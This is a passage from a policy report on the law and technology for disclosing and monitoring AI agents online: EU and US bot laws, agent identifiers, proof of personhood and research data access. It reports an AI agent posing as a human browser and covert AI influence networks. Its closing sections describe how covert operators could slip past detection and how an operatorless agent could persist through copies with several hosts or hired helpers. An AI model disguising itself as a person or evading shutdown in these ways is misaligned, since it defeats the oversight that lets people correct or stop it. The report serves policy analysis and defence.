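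The rules on human review leave another gap. The Commission warns companies not to avoid disclosure by saying that a human could have stepped in. But people need not disclose AI-written replies that they properly review and send themselves. The Commission also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. The Zurich team checked each of its Reddit comments before posting, so a repeat of its experiment might escape the disclosure duty on both grounds, though it would still have to follow research ethics rules.

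National authorities do most of the enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A platform that only carries other people's AI posts has no labelling duty under this law, though the Commission encourages it to preserve labels. An authority can easily find a company that sells reply bots, but it would need the platform's records, and perhaps the exchange's, to identify and fine the owner of an unlabelled pseudonymous account.

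The AI Act has also banned harmful AI-based manipulation and deception since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban might apply to some covert political networks that ignore the labelling rules, but investigators would have to prove harm, and they have rarely managed to show that such networks changed anyone's opinion.

### American bot laws

American state laws apply mainly to sales. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to mislead people in California about a bot's artificial identity with the intent to deceive them about its message in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. A canal joke from Harbour Clerk would not break this law. The law would cover a covert campaign about data centres only if the campaign aimed to influence a vote, and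 somebody would have to prove the intent to deceive.

The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), a bill to extend the law, stalled in committee in August 2025. Its sponsor wanted a simple factual disclosure and told the California Assembly that people deserve to know whether they are talking to a person or a bot.

Other states require less proof. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) explains that Maine requires disclosure in trade whenever a customer might mistake a bot for a human, without proof that anyone did. New Jersey's rule covers the sale or advertising of merchandise and real estate. In Utah, an ordinary seller generally has to disclose an AI only if the customer asks. DLA Piper reads these laws as applying to one-to-one conversations, so they might cover an iLands agent pitching a research brief by email but not a post to a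 quarter of a million followers.

Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* counts 11 states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. Much of this newer legislation concerns companion chatbots. Connecticut has required them since October 2026 to repeat the disclosure every three hours in a continuing conversation, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. That requirement suits an app that someone talks to for hours, but it has little relevance to an account on X.

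The federal government may also challenge the state laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force for that purpose, and in February 2026 the White House pressed Utah's legislators over an AI transparency bill, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

### Bots posing as agents and agents posing as people

An *agent identifier* is supposed to be harder to fake than a label, which anyone can copy, because it ties an agent's actions to a cryptographic key. Ethereum developers have proposed several versions. ERC-8004 would set up public registries of agents' identities and reputations, and ERC-8126 would add a risk score from 0 to 100. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 standards written directly for AI agents had reached final status, although developers already use many draft standards.

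Even a finished standard would not verify how autonomous an agent is. In Xia and colleagues' formal description, an agent has an identifier, keys, declared abilities, a stated level of autonomy and a reference to a model that may be opaque. Dana could register Harbour Clerk as fully autonomous and then write its posts herself, and every signature would still be valid.

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports two cases that show the uses and limits of identifiers. The figures come from Cequence, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem. In one case, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in a week of October 2026 from software that used the name of a popular AI agent. Attackers were trying out stolen passwords, so every visit went to the sign-in page, and all of them failed. The false agent made about one and a half times as many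 visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

A signed identifier would have exposed this impostor. The real agent's maker would publish a public key and sign each visit with the matching private key. The marketplace could then turn away any visitor that used the agent's name without a valid signature.

In the second case, a real agent posed as a person. A consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, and the next day new automated traffic appeared on a telecom company's website. The traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000. The agent signed in, passed extra security checks, looked at bills and put phones in shopping carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Cequence classed the traffic as automated but harmless, and the agent was allowed to continue.

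A browser update revealed this agent. An identifier would not have, because software disguised as a person's browser does not sign its visits as an agent. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new browser version, but this traffic switched almost completely in about 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a whole fleet. Harbour Clerk runs in a single browser on Dana's computer, so the timing of its update would not stand out.

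Identifiers can protect honest agents from imitation, but they cannot expose covert agents as long as humans are free to visit sites without identifying themselves.

### Proof of personhood

Some proposals would make the human side provable too. *Proof of personhood* is a credential showing that an account holder is a real person and, in stricter versions, that the person has no other account on the same site. In one common design, an issuer checks each person once, perhaps with an identity document or an eye scan, and the person's device keeps a secret number. For each site, the device calculates:

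pseudonym = hash(secret number, name of the site)

The hash is a scrambled value that nobody can feasibly reverse. The device also sends a mathematical proof that the number belongs to someone the issuer has checked, without revealing who. A person always has the same pseudonym on X, so X would notice a second account. Their pseudonym on Reddit is different, so the two companies cannot use it to match their users.

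This proves that a person passed a check, but not that the person writes the posts. Dana could obtain the credential and hand the account over to Harbour Clerk. Large networks would find this harder. The Israeli company IntelEye would have needed about 1,000 people to lend it their credentials, one for each of its working accounts. At an invented price of $50 each, the total would be $50,000. A government could easily afford that, but a spammer who makes a few dollars per account could not.

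Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge objections to identity checks. Millions of people online have no identity documents, collecting biometric data threatens privacy, thieves can take over verified accounts, and real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. In response, the researchers suggest letting verified people post anonymously, repeating the checks from time to time, and charging a symbolic subscription fee to deter botnets.

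The reply on privacy is fairly good for platforms, which need never learn a user's name. But the user still has to trust the issuer, and for a dissident the issuer may be the government they are hiding from. The reply on exclusion is weaker. A one-dollar fee can keep out someone without a bank card, and frequent checks are hardest on people who already have trouble with their identity papers. Platforms could make the credential optional, but if they rank verified accounts higher, people without papers will lose much of their audience.

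A verification badge can also mislead people if the platform hasn't checked who is behind the account. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly because anyone could buy a "verified" blue checkmark without X meaningfully checking who they were.

### Withholding money instead of banning accounts

Platforms could respond to suspicious accounts with milder measures than bans. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms pay nothing for content spread by malicious swarms, discount artificial engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic.

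This still requires detection, but false alarms would affect far fewer people. The imaginary detector described earlier wrongly flagged 49,500 human accounts out of a million. Suppose only 5,000 of those million accounts earn payouts, and the platform checks each one just before paying it. At the same 5% error rate, the detector would wrongly flag at most 250 people. The platform could hold their money for a few weeks while a person reviewed each case, and pay in full if the suspicion was mistaken.

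The measure would work best against accounts that post for advertising revenue, such as the six in X's lawsuit over creator payouts. It would not have affected Truth Terminal, whose money did not come from X, and state-backed networks don't need X's money.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let each user hide them. A mistaken label would again do less damage than a ban. But a swarm could file false reports against its opponents until the shields hid real people's posts.

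### Incident reports, researchers and an observatory

Entries in existing incident databases can lack important details. The OECD's entry on the theft from aixbt, whose summary and classification are AI-generated, describes the event as a "malfunction or misuse" without specifying whether the agent failed or an intruder used its controls. A more useful report would record who held the keys, whether a spending limit applied, and what part the model played in the transfer, according to the logs. Operators have little reason to volunteer this information, especially while their token is losing value.

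Outside researchers could investigate such cases if they had the data. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers who meet certain conditions can request publicly accessible data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data from these platforms, such as records of what users saw, to study systemic risks in the EU.

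Those records could show how many people an AI-run network had reached, which most investigations so far have not reported. But a study of Chinese accounts and American electricity bills would probably not qualify, because the risk has to concern the EU. Smaller sites have no duty to share such records.

X ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and its terms forbid scraping. The European Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Outside Europe, researchers depend largely on data they can afford to buy or that platforms decide to release.

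Schroeder and colleagues propose an *AI Influence Observatory*, a network of academic groups, charities and international institutions that would bring the scattered evidence together. Members would agree on standards of evidence, give vetted researchers a protected place to analyse data, and combine technical signals with the work of journalists and whistleblowers. For serious cross-border incidents, an impartial body would examine the claims and publish verified reports. Regulators could use the observatory's reports as evidence, but the observatory itself would not punish anyone.

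DiResta thought that OpenAI and X might have found parts of the same network in the data-centre campaign. An observatory with account names from both companies could have checked this by comparing the lists, and with X's viewing records it could have reported how many people saw the posts.

The data would be hard to get, because the proposal relies on narrow, privacy-preserving contributions from companies, and a company that shares nothing avoids work and embarrassment. Schroeder and colleagues expect politicians to resist too, since domestic parties are often among the main sources of manipulation. An observatory that could investigate only foreign networks would be easier to set up but would miss much of the problem.

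### What monitoring could achieve in three cases

Monitoring an agent is already feasible if its operator discloses it. The operator can label the account, give their own name, sign the agent's actions with a published key and list its wallets. These steps don't prove how much the model, rather than a person, decides. To check that, the operator could let an auditor read the model company's logs, and the operator's consent would mostly remove the privacy objection. Exchanges could demand such an audit before listing a token that its promoters advertise as belonging to an autonomous agent. They would lose some trading fees by doing so, which may be why buyers rarely see these audits.

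Operators of covert commercial or political networks will not volunteer information, so the realistic aim is to make their networks smaller and more expensive to run. Size is such a network's main weakness, because an operator who needs a thousand logins usually saves money by buying them in bulk, sharing servers and reusing prompts. Platforms and model companies can each find part of that pattern, and would find more by comparing records. An operator who runs 20 accounts on an open-weight model, with separate connections and real people's credentials, could probably avoid most of these checks, but would also reach fewer people unless the posts were unusually popular.

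Disclosure law is least useful against an agent without an operator. The agent's original developer may still have duties as a provider, but nobody is left to correct its behaviour, and a fine would not stop it. The agent still needs a model, a server and money, and must keep paying for whatever it rents. A host can switch off a server within minutes, a model company can close an account, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze a balance.

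These companies first have to notice the agent, but an agent that pays on time and attracts no complaints looks much like any other customer. A host could require a person to respond once a year, though a helper or a hired stranger could do that for the agent. If the agent has copies with several hosts, one host may shut down its copy without the others learning of the problem.
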